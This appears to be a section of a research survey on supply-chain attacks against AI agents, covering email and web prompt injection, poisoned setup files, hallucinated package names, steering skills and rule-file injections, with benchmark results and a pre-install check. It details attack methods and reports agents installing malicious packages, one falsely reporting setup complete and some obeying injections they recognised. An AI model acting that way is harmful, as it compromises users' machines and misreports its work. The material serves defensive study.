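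This attack needed neither private data nor a way to send anything outside the company. The forwarded invoice would have reached the accounts department from a colleague's mailbox, so a ban on outside recipients would not have helped. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent does not identify any company that paid.

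Counts of prompt injection in real email mostly measure attempts to fool security filters, not to take over agents. Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* reports that almost all the injections the company had seen until then were meant to make AI filters classify an email as harmless. In one case, the attacker had copied text from a genuine newsletter into a phishing email. Sublime Security thinks this could sway a filter if the other warning signs are weak, but such text is not a prompt injection in the sense of an instruction that an agent obeys. Even with these cases included, Sublime estimates that prompt injections make up less than 1% of the traffic it sees, according to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*.

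Invisible characters do not prove an injection either. While working on prompt injection protection, Microsoft (2026) discovered a mass phishing campaign that used tag characters to split words such as "funding" so that ordinary filters would miss them. The campaign reached 2.37 million messages a weekday and failed, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*. A detector that treated every tag character as an attack on an AI would have misclassified all those messages.

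*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Forcepoint, another security company, also found hidden instructions on live websites, according to Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*. Microsoft warns of a commercial variant, in which a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page influences the assistant's later advice. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button and, weeks later, commits millions to a supplier that the assistant strongly recommends.

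Criminals can also buy tools for these attacks. According to eSecurity Planet, the security company Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that some advertised services started at about $150 a month. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work.

There is more evidence of attempted attacks of this kind than of successful ones. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers were experimenting, but that evidence of broad exploitation was still limited. Some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed because the agent acts through its user's account. In Marta's case, the only trace of the theft might be a message in her sent folder.

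## How coding agents install malicious packages during project setup

A program that arrives as source code usually won't run until someone installs its dependencies. The README and a few setup files contain the instructions, and a developer can leave this to a coding agent, which reads the files, runs the installation commands and checks that the program starts. Because the user wants the agent to follow these instructions, an attacker who can change them can get a malicious package installed by adding one ordinary-looking installation line, without the hidden text of a prompt injection.

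In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested how well agents withstand an attacker who edits only a project's documentation and setup files and puts no malicious code in the project. The edit can send the agent to a registry the attacker runs, give it the wrong package name, or have it install an old version with a known security flaw. The attacker can get the edit in front of an agent by publishing a convincing new project, copying an existing one and changing a single dependency, or proposing a "correction" to a popular project's README. Bagmar and Saraf say that projects often merge documentation-only pull requests automatically.

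The study defines a safe installation by three properties. The package must be authentic, meaning it comes from a trusted registry; intended, meaning its name is that of the package the developer needs; and safe, in the narrow sense that the requested version has no known, unpatched vulnerability. Encryption protects the download in transit but doesn't show whether it was the right package to download. None of the four harnesses in the study checked any of the three properties automatically.

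Developers took the same risk before agents existed, but a person running the command may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address before pressing Enter. An agent that approves its own commands removes that chance. Bagmar and Saraf did not test human developers, so their results don't show whether agents do worse than people.

### What the agents caught and what they installed

In June 2026 the researchers built small Python projects for twelve attack scenarios, each with working code and an attack in its setup instructions or program output. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) and seven models, counting as one model Cursor's automatic setting, which picks a model for each request. Every agent received the same request to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loads, with no advice about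 security.

Each combination faced each attack 10 or 30 times. The sets of 30 covered ten different packages, three times each. The score depended on which packages ended up on the system and where they came from. Nobody had registered the misspelled names, so for those the score depended on whether the agent ran the installation command. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the attack before installing anything. A later warning counted as a failure because the malicious code might already have run. This rule is realistic, since *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 68.6% of 846 malicious packages attacked during installation.

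The table adds up the results for all nine combinations.

| What the attacker used | Caught before installation | Worst and best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 29 and 30 of 30 |
| Swapped letters in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 | 30 of 30 in all |
| Changed separator, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | 217 of 270 | 2 and 30 of 30 |
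| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 | 13 and 30 of 30 |
| 377 misspellings in one dependency file | 44 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Extra registry with a higher version number | 55 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the developer's own machine | 17 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Extra registry listed inside the dependency file | 25 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
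| Build file that redirects the installer | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 in all |
| Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 in all |

The agents did best against typosquatting (malicious packages with misspelled names), which criminals had long used on people. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found it in 61% of 174 malicious packages from real attacks between 2015 and 2019. Bagmar and Saraf suspect the agents did better here because the models' training data contains many security warnings about misspelled names but few about malicious registries, though they did not test this.

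Changed separators were harder to spot because the result looks like another legitimate spelling. Cursor installed the wrong name in 28 of 30 runs. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 caught the wrong name in all 30 runs, Haiku 4.5 in 23, and Sonnet 4.6 in 19. A more capable model was therefore not always safer, since Sonnet is larger than Haiku. In 68 of the 91 failures with single misspelled names, the agent noticed its mistake after running the command, which would have been too late if an attacker had registered the name.

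Coding agents usually did not notice untrusted registries. Python's installer, pip, has an option for consulting a second registry in addition to PyPI, and companies routinely use it for their internal packages. Bagmar and Saraf found the option in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, by a rough count. An agent therefore can't tell from the option alone whether a registry is safe, and has to find out who runs it or look at what it supplies.

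Opus 4.8 did look in the runs where it refused the registry on the developer's own machine. It downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys and sent them to a server. In a run that failed, Sonnet 4.6 never opened the package and reported that setup was complete. (The researchers' test package recorded only the names of such secrets, and nothing left the machine.)

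An attacker can also list the extra registry inside the dependency file. The installation command then names only that file, so a developer asked to approve the command sees nothing odd. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code read the file line by line and caught the attack every time, while Haiku 4.5 and Cursor never caught it.

In another project, a build file switched the installer to a configuration that added the attacker's registry, and the README included a warning that manual installation would fail. Haiku 4.5 often quoted the configuration in its log but failed to recognize the attack because it mistook the registry for part of a company's internal systems.

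Every agent refused the package that an error message recommended. The agents noticed that the name was missing from the project's dependency lists and that the project already contained the module in question. A less clumsy error message might succeed, since Bagmar and Saraf tested only one. But the same agents accepted an unknown registry from a README, so they seem to distrust program output much more than documentation.

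Coding agents are also vulnerable outside Python. The researchers repeated some attacks with npm and with Cargo, Rust's package tool, using Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Only Opus refused an untrusted registry before installation, and it did so only on npm when the registry was on the internet. On npm, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 also installed a misspelled package without comment. The malicious npm package ran its code from an installation script, which npm 12 would block by default, but code that runs on first use would still run.

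### How a version number can replace a trusted package

Someone used the usual form of dependency confusion against PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as an internal PyTorch dependency, and it stole login keys from people who ran the standard installation.

Bagmar and Saraf's test works in the opposite direction. The project needs a private package, "httpclient", which is not on PyPI. The README gives a command to add what looks like the company's internal registry and install httpclient along with several well-known public packages, including the testing tool pytest. The agent has a good reason to run this command because httpclient isn't available anywhere else.

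But pip looks up every package in both registries, not just httpclient, and takes the highest version number it finds. The attacker's registry also offers a "pytest" numbered 99.0.0, far above the genuine version, so pip installs the attacker's copy even though neither the agent nor the developer chose it. In every failed run, both malicious packages executed their code.

All five combinations with Claude Code or Copilot CLI caught the attack in every run, while those with Codex CLI or Cursor caught it in 5 of 40 runs. Some successes may have been luck. Bagmar and Saraf observed that models split the installation into separate commands to avoid version conflicts, and that the same model followed the README word for word in other runs. The attack would fail if the installer took each package from one designated registry, because there would be no second version number to compare.

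### The same model in two harnesses

To separate the harness's effect from the model's, Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model on identical copies of a project in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the developer's own machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Copilot CLI did better against other attacks.

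| Attack and model | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Registry on the developer's own machine, Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Registry on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Build file that redirects the installer, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Changed separators and misspellings with an excuse, Sonnet 4.6 | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code previewing each command for approval, which they think gives the model a moment to respond to warning signs. Copilot CLI ran with a setting that executes commands at once. They attribute the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt, which made its models cautious about unknown outside addresses. For misspelled names, they point to the order in which Sonnet worked. It ran the README's installation line directly in Claude Code, but first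 rewrote the dependency file in Copilot CLI.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment swapped the whole harness, including its prompts and tools, so it can't show which part made the difference. The runs were also non-interactive, so nobody could answer an approval request. A registry on the developer's own machine is an awkward test of judgement because an agent can reasonably take it for a local development copy, and the researchers left it out of a later experiment for that reason.

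*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses, switching one protection on or off at a time. In the approval tests, project files presented harmful steps, such as uploading a secret token, as necessary parts of the work. When a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the agent's permission requests, 29.2% of the intended harmful effects occurred, compared with 95.6% under automatic approval. The agents also met more of the user's requirements without the review (95.4% instead of 77.1%), which helps explain why people turn approvals off. A human reviewer might do better or worse than the second model, and might become less careful after dozens of requests in a day.

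Cutting off the network helped against packages that send out data during installation or testing. It reduced harmful effects from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents met 24.5 percentage points fewer of the requirements. Nearly all of that loss came from requirements that needed the network. Project setup also needs the network to download dependencies, so a harness would need to allow connections to approved registries and block the rest.

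### Versions with known vulnerabilities

A dependency file can pin a package, which means requiring one exact version of it. Bagmar and Saraf pinned ten popular packages to versions with published vulnerabilities. The agents they tested installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Only Opus 4.8 mentioned the problem, and only after installing the package. It did so in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI.

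A late warning is more useful for an old flaw than for a malicious package, because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. The developer still has time to update before releasing the program. The researchers still count these cases as failures because the agent could have refused first. The models could describe the vulnerabilities when asked directly.

In another experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to install 20 vulnerable packages for each of Python, Rust and JavaScript. The Python and Rust installers print no security warnings, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities in those packages. The JavaScript installer, npm, prints a security report after installing. Opus passed it on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in one.

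Opus gave no warnings in the Python cases, which is surprising after its 28 warnings in the main test. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to how the task was presented to the model. However, the vulnerabilities in this experiment came from a 2026 collection, and some may have been too recent for the model to recognize without checking a current database.

Agents also sometimes choose vulnerable versions when they select dependencies themselves. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110). A safe version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31%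 of the people's.

The agents' mistakes were also harder to fix. In 36.8% of them, compared with 12.9% of people's, the nearest safe release was a new major version, which can break a program that relies on the old one. Overall, the agents' pull requests introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people's fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

Much of that last contrast could come from how work is divided. If maintainers handle security updates themselves and give agents other jobs, people will fix more vulnerabilities no matter how well the agents choose. Singla and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks. The gap between 2.46% and 1.64% depends less on who handles security updates, but it is under one percentage point and could still reflect different projects or assignments.

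Bagmar and Saraf go too far in regarding their 270 installations as the mechanism behind these figures, because their agents installed versions that somebody else had pinned, while an agent that writes a pull request often picks the version itself. In both situations, a lookup in a vulnerability database would have caught most of the errors.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Bagmar and Saraf tested only newly downloaded projects, not changes that a maintainer had merged into a project already in use. They tested one form of each attack, except for misspelled names and vulnerable versions, so different wording or another registry address could change the rates. Providers also update models without renaming them, so the figures describe the models only as they were in June 2026.

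Such attacks can also occur during tasks other than setup. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned projects, contains 384 successfully poisoned tasks from 136 open-source projects. Only 49 of the tasks involve setup, while 121 involve fixing a reported problem.

A field test confirms that agents inside companies install packages because documentation mentions them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli startup searched 6,214 web domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for files called llms.txt or llms-full.txt. Companies use these files to provide documentation for AI agents. On 120 sites, the file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered.

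The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when they ran. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes agents were involved.

A company's documentation can name a package correctly and become dangerous years later, when the owner gives up the name and a stranger registers it, so none of this required an attacker to edit anything. "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth," said Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, who said the people supervising the agents don't question the documents either. The test doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. It also concerns package names that agents found in documents, which is a different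 problem from names that they invent.

At least one attacker has tried something similar on purpose. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports a case that the company Forever Security published on 22 October 2026. A text file found in a Downloads folder contained instructions intended to make Codex install a malicious package.

### Security instructions and a check before installation

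Bagmar and Saraf tested whether adding security advice to the request helped the three Codex models catch the attack that lists an extra registry inside the dependency file, with 15 runs for each version of the advice. Without advice, the models never caught the attack in this test. A general request to be careful raised detection to 33%, and a request to verify package names and sources raised it to 87%. A strict rule reached 93%, but it practically described the attack by naming the installer option to look for. The improvement may look larger than it is, because the same models caught this attack in 9 of 30 runs without advice in the main test.

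The same advice covered names and sources but not versions, and it had no effect on a pinned version with a known vulnerability, which the models installed every time. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check each version for known vulnerabilities, it refused in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction, though they tested only one package. A user who relies on such instructions therefore has to anticipate every kind of attack.

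A security review after installation can uncover a compromise but not prevent it. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious httpclient package in all ten runs. After each installation, the user casually asked for a quick security review of what the agent had installed. The agent found the malicious code every time and recommended removing the package, but the code had already run.

The researchers therefore wrote a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, a program of about 400 lines that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to install a Python package with pip. It compares the package name with those of popular packages, including versions with swapped letters or different separators. It also checks whether the name exists on PyPI and whether the first release is at least thirty days old.

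It also searches the command and the dependency files for unknown registries, detects changes to the installer configuration, and looks up pinned versions in OSV, a public vulnerability database. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can then correct the command or ask the user.

The check stopped ten of the eleven attacks the researchers tested it on. It missed the one that used an error message, because the recommended package exists on PyPI and the command looks normal. Every agent had refused that attack without the check's help. The check also caught the vulnerable versions that no agent had refused.

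False alarms are the main drawback of these checks. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, such as "tomli", which is one letter away from "toml". This figure excludes the version check, which would probably interrupt developers much more often. Bagmar and Saraf roughly estimate that 155,000 public repositories pin a vulnerable version of one of 20 common Python packages. A company with a private registry would also have to add that registry to the list of trusted sources, or the source check would block its normal installations.

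The researchers tested the check on the attacks they designed it for, and against attackers who didn't know about it. In their outline of the program, the check accepts any registry whose address contains a trusted address. A lookalike address that contains "pypi.org" would therefore pass, in the same way that phishing sites fool people. Comparing the exact domain name would fix this.

The check also lets through installation commands that name neither a package nor a dependency file and install whatever the project requires. An attacker could put such a command in the README, where the agent is likely to follow it. Closing this gap requires a larger change. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a finished version examine every package the installer has selected, instead of the text of the command.

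## How agents come to ask for packages that do not exist

A coding agent often chooses a program's dependencies itself, and sometimes it names a package that nobody has published. Researchers call this package hallucination. An attacker who learns of such a name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for agents and developers to install it. Because the model supplies the name, nobody has to plant a wrong name or an unknown registry in the project's files, as the attacks on project setup required.

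Models invent package names because they predict likely text instead of looking packages up. According to the security company Aikido, a model merged the names of two real npm tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift", which did not exist. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the danger of such invented names in 2023. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) recounts the April 2025 conversation that produced the term "slopsquatting", the usual name for registering packages under these names.

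To find names to register, an attacker asks the models that developers use programming questions, collects the package names in the answers and keeps those missing from the registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that a search as large as its own study costs about $1,160 in model fees. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

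If an agent tries to install a package whose name nobody has registered, it gets an error and can look for another package. Once someone registers the name, the same command succeeds. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking whether a package exists is therefore not enough to protect an agent. Requiring a minimum age, such as the thirty days in Bagmar and Saraf's check, helps, but attackers can get around it by registering the name early and waiting.

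### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, though the models they tested are now old. They had three GPT models and 13 open models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist, including 205,474 different made-up names. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

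A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker, because the next user will get a different one. To test for repetition, the researchers ran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name ten more times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Restricting the models to their more probable words did not lower the overall rate of invented names, so many of these names seem to be stable errors rather than accidents of random sampling.

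Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

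GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out from the commercial ones.

Churilov concludes that these models match the best of 2024, but the comparison is rough. He took names from installation commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

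Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python package names on average. The rate fell to 11.5% when the researchers added retrieved information to the prompt. Retraining can reduce the rate further, but it can also make a model worse at programming. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained one DeepSeek model, its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, and the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

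All these rates come from models that answered a prompt without searching a registry. An agent that looks up packages before choosing one might invent far fewer, but Churilov did not test such agents.

### Which names are worth registering

Among the 2024 models, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four AI companies. He suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far. Just over half of the 104 names are one character away from a real package. An outsider can't register all of them, because four are in a part of npm reserved for one organisation and PyPI prohibits some names.

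A package name's value to an attacker depends on the expected number of installations. This is the number of requests, times the chance that the answer contains the name, times the chance that the package is then installed without anyone checking it.

The 104 shared names appeared 2,699 times in 199,840 answers. On average, each name appeared about 26 times, or once in 7,700 answers. If an attacker registers one average name, developers then make a million similar requests, and one mention in ten leads to an unchecked installation, the attacker can expect 13 installations. The table compares this name with two others.

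| Invented name | Requests | Chance of the name | Chance that nobody checks | Expected installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shared name | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 0.00013 (measured) | 0.1 (assumed) | 13 |
| Name that appeared once in the study | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 0.000005 (measured) | 0.1 (assumed) | 0.5 |
| Name that a model always gives for one narrow task | 2,000 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | 200 |

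A nonexistent package name that agents suggest reliably on a narrow task can therefore bring an attacker more installations than one they suggest rarely across all of programming. The share of mentioned packages that agents actually install matters just as much. If agents installed every package they mentioned, the average shared name would bring 130 installations instead of 13. Nobody has measured that share for ordinary users, so the results illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast real attacks.

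### Invented names that someone did register

People and agents do install such packages, as two harmless registrations have shown. In one, Lanyado registered "huggingface-cli", a name that models had invented, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Aikido. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the README of one of its public projects.

In the other case, Eriksen claimed the name react-codeshift on npm on 14 January 2026, before an attacker could, as he recounts in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it. People had copied the instructions from one project to another, and even translated them into Japanese, without checking that the package existed. His empty package began to receive downloads. Once an invented name gets into documentation, agents can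 keep requesting it whether or not a model would invent it again.

Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 were registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. It is unclear how many of the others were malicious, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them and researchers also reserve such names to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already taken down.

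Churilov also discloses that his list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. He found no sign that this led to more registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything less than a roughly tenfold increase.

Security companies have attributed several larger campaigns to slopsquatting. Particle News' *phantomraven campaign exploits npm with 126 credential stealing packages* describes one in which the attackers chose plausible names that models "may recommend", and their packages had more than 86,000 downloads. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes another from August 2026, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 packages in it. Although its title calls the campaign slopsquatting, OpenSourceMalware considers it possible that the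 attackers generated the names at random.

A stronger candidate is "unused-imports", a malicious npm package whose name models suggest in place of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) reports that it still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, although npm had put it under a security hold. But a person could shorten the real name in the same way, so it's unclear from the downloads how many victims followed a model's advice. These cases show that criminals have put malware under names that models suggest, but not how many infections began with a name that a model made up.

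The idea also works for skills, which are folders of instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to learn a kind of task. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) registered skill names that assistants had invented and used them to run code through three AI assistants in public use.

### Steering an agent with a skill

An attacker can pick a package name, register it, and publish instructions that make agents prefer it, rather than wait for a model to make up a useful name by mistake. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls this Dependency Steering. A user installs a skill that seems to offer ordinary programming advice, and the skill then influences which packages the agent chooses in every later task. The attacker never sees the user's requests and doesn't need to change the model.

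The researchers had one language model write additions to a harmless skill and phrase them as company security policy. They scored each addition by how fully the target model adopted the attacker's package, from a passing mention to working code that used it. The system stored the arguments that worked and reused them in later attempts.

They tested five open models on held-out Python prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' collection. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's substitute for the popular web communication package `requests` appeared among the imports, installation commands or declared dependencies.

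| Model | Plain recommendation in the skill | Optimised skill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100% |

These figures are for model-written prompts about long-popular packages. The optimised skills succeeded in 21.4% to 62.1% of cases on the most popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The Qwen programming models often followed even the plain recommendation. Following skills closely makes a model more useful to honest users but also easier for attackers to steer.

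The main tests did not require the skill to look innocent. When the researchers removed the package name from the text or disguised it heavily, the attack never succeeded. A reviewer who compares every package name in a skill with a list of trusted packages could therefore spot one that isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, not whether anything got installed, and they tested no commercial agents.

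Five of eight security scanner set-ups did not flag the skills, and one reported only a low risk. Snyk's red-teaming tool and SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behavior, flagged the skills made for all five models. The researchers then gave the two tools' findings to the system that wrote the skills. Snyk's tool did not flag the revised version, and SandyClaw downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in 65.5% of cases.

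### Steering an agent with a project's rule file

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, did test commercial agents and ran the resulting code. A rule file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains a project's conventions, and many coding agents load it automatically. Developers often download one that somebody else wrote. The attacker adds an instruction to replace a well-known package with a malicious copy. (The researchers call this a package hallucination attack, although the model doesn't invent the name.)

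The PackHallu method refines the instruction by testing it on an agent that the attacker runs privately. After each round, a language model criticises the current wording, proposes a strategy and writes new versions. PackHallu counts how often the malicious package appears anywhere in the agent's simulated work, including its reasoning, because the final code alone shows too little about which versions nearly worked.

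The researchers built working copies of ten real packages, added a harmless line that announced the attack, and put them in a local imitation of PyPI. They switched off the agents' approval prompts. On BigCodeBench, where an agent writes a program from scratch, they tested five open models in the OpenHands harness. On average, the agent imported the malicious package in 79.3% of tasks, and the package's code ran in 67.7%.

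The researchers optimised an instruction on Qwen3-Coder-30B in OpenHands, and it also worked on other agents. They tested those agents on the same benchmark, with five different packages.

| Agent | Imported the malicious package (lowest to highest of five packages) |
|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 38.6% to 97.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% to 59.0% |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 69.4% to 98.0% |
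| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 81.4% to 95.7% |

Within OpenHands, models that solved more tasks tended to be easier to steer. Very popular packages were harder to replace, perhaps because the models had seen them used so often.

The attack was much weaker in existing projects. On RefactorBench, which asks for changes across several files of a real project, agents imported the malicious package in 18.6% of tasks and ran it in 16.3%, though there were only 43 tasks. Wang and colleagues think the surrounding code drew attention away from the instruction. The existing code also imported the real package already, which gives an agent a reason to keep it. The BigCodeBench figures probably overstate the danger for a team that maintains an established program.

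In 87 logged Claude Code tasks that needed the mathematics package NumPy, the agent used the malicious copy in 27. In 22 of those it cited the rule file as its reason, and in three it recognised the injection and complied anyway. It refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and silently ignored the instruction in 11. In the remaining 33 it tried to import the copy, got an error because the copy was not yet installed, and went back to NumPy. The attack's failure in those 33 tasks depended on the agent not installing the copy, which was available from the registry.

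The researchers also gave five prompt-injection detectors 100 harmless rule files and 100 with PackHallu's instruction added.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100 | 3 |
| PromptGuard | 46 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | 49 | 16 |
| PromptArmor, with GPT-5 | 20 | 34 |
| PIShield | 21 | 11 |

Of the five detectors, PromptArmor caught the most malicious rule files but also flagged a third of the harmless ones, because harmless rule files also consist of instructions to the agent and may tell it to prefer one package over another. To tell the two apart, a detector would have to find out what the recommended package is and who published it, but all five judged only the text.

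## Malicious skills, plugins and extensions for agents

Dependency Steering used a skill to change which package an agent chose. A malicious skill can also steal the user's passwords directly, either by telling the agent to collect them and send them to the attacker or by supplying a script that does so. Skills are one of four main things users add to their agents.

| Addition | What it contains | What it can do |
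|---|---|---|
| Skill | Written instructions, often with scripts | Direct the agent to use any tool it has |
| Plugin | A bundle that can include skills, commands, scripts and connector settings | Do everything a skill can, and run scripts automatically, for example when a session starts |
| Editor extension | A program that runs inside a code editor | Act on the machine directly, without going through the model |
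| Connector | A program or online service that gives the agent new tools, such as one for sending email | See the data the agent passes to it, and return text that the agent reads |

The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, which would limit what it can reach, so every part has all the user's permissions. The user consents only once, at installation. A skill can then call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a connector, without the user approving each step. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, so it doesn't need a software flaw to get in.

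On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a common plugin format called Agent Plugins 1.0, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). Developers can use it to write one plugin that works with several agents, which also means attackers can target several agents with one malicious plugin.

### Why a skill is harder to check than a package

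A scanner can check a package for code that reads key files or contacts an unknown server, but the harmful part of a skill may be an ordinary English sentence. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, give the example of a presentation-editing skill with an instruction to back up the document after every change, using a script that uploads it to the attacker's server. Many legitimate skills also make backups, so a reviewer would have to find out who owns the server to recognize the attack.

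*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes skills as a mix of code and prompt, which puts them outside the defences designed for either alone. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) examined thousands of skills and found that many malicious ones relied on prompt injections, which malware scanners often miss. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes malicious skills that conceal instructions from reviewers. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had analysed 35,878 skills for an earlier report.

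A skill can also tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address, whose owner can change them at any time. AIR, a company that sells security products, tested this in June 2026 with a skill that did no damage. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. AIR then replaced the content behind the link. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's pull request and review on GitHub and concludes that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack because they examined the skill before the change.

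### The early campaigns on OpenClaw's marketplace

Criminals began publishing malicious skills soon after OpenClaw became popular. They published 28 between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February, according to OpenSourceMalware. Most were on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The skills posed as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading and installed malware that stole wallet keys, browser passwords and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines.

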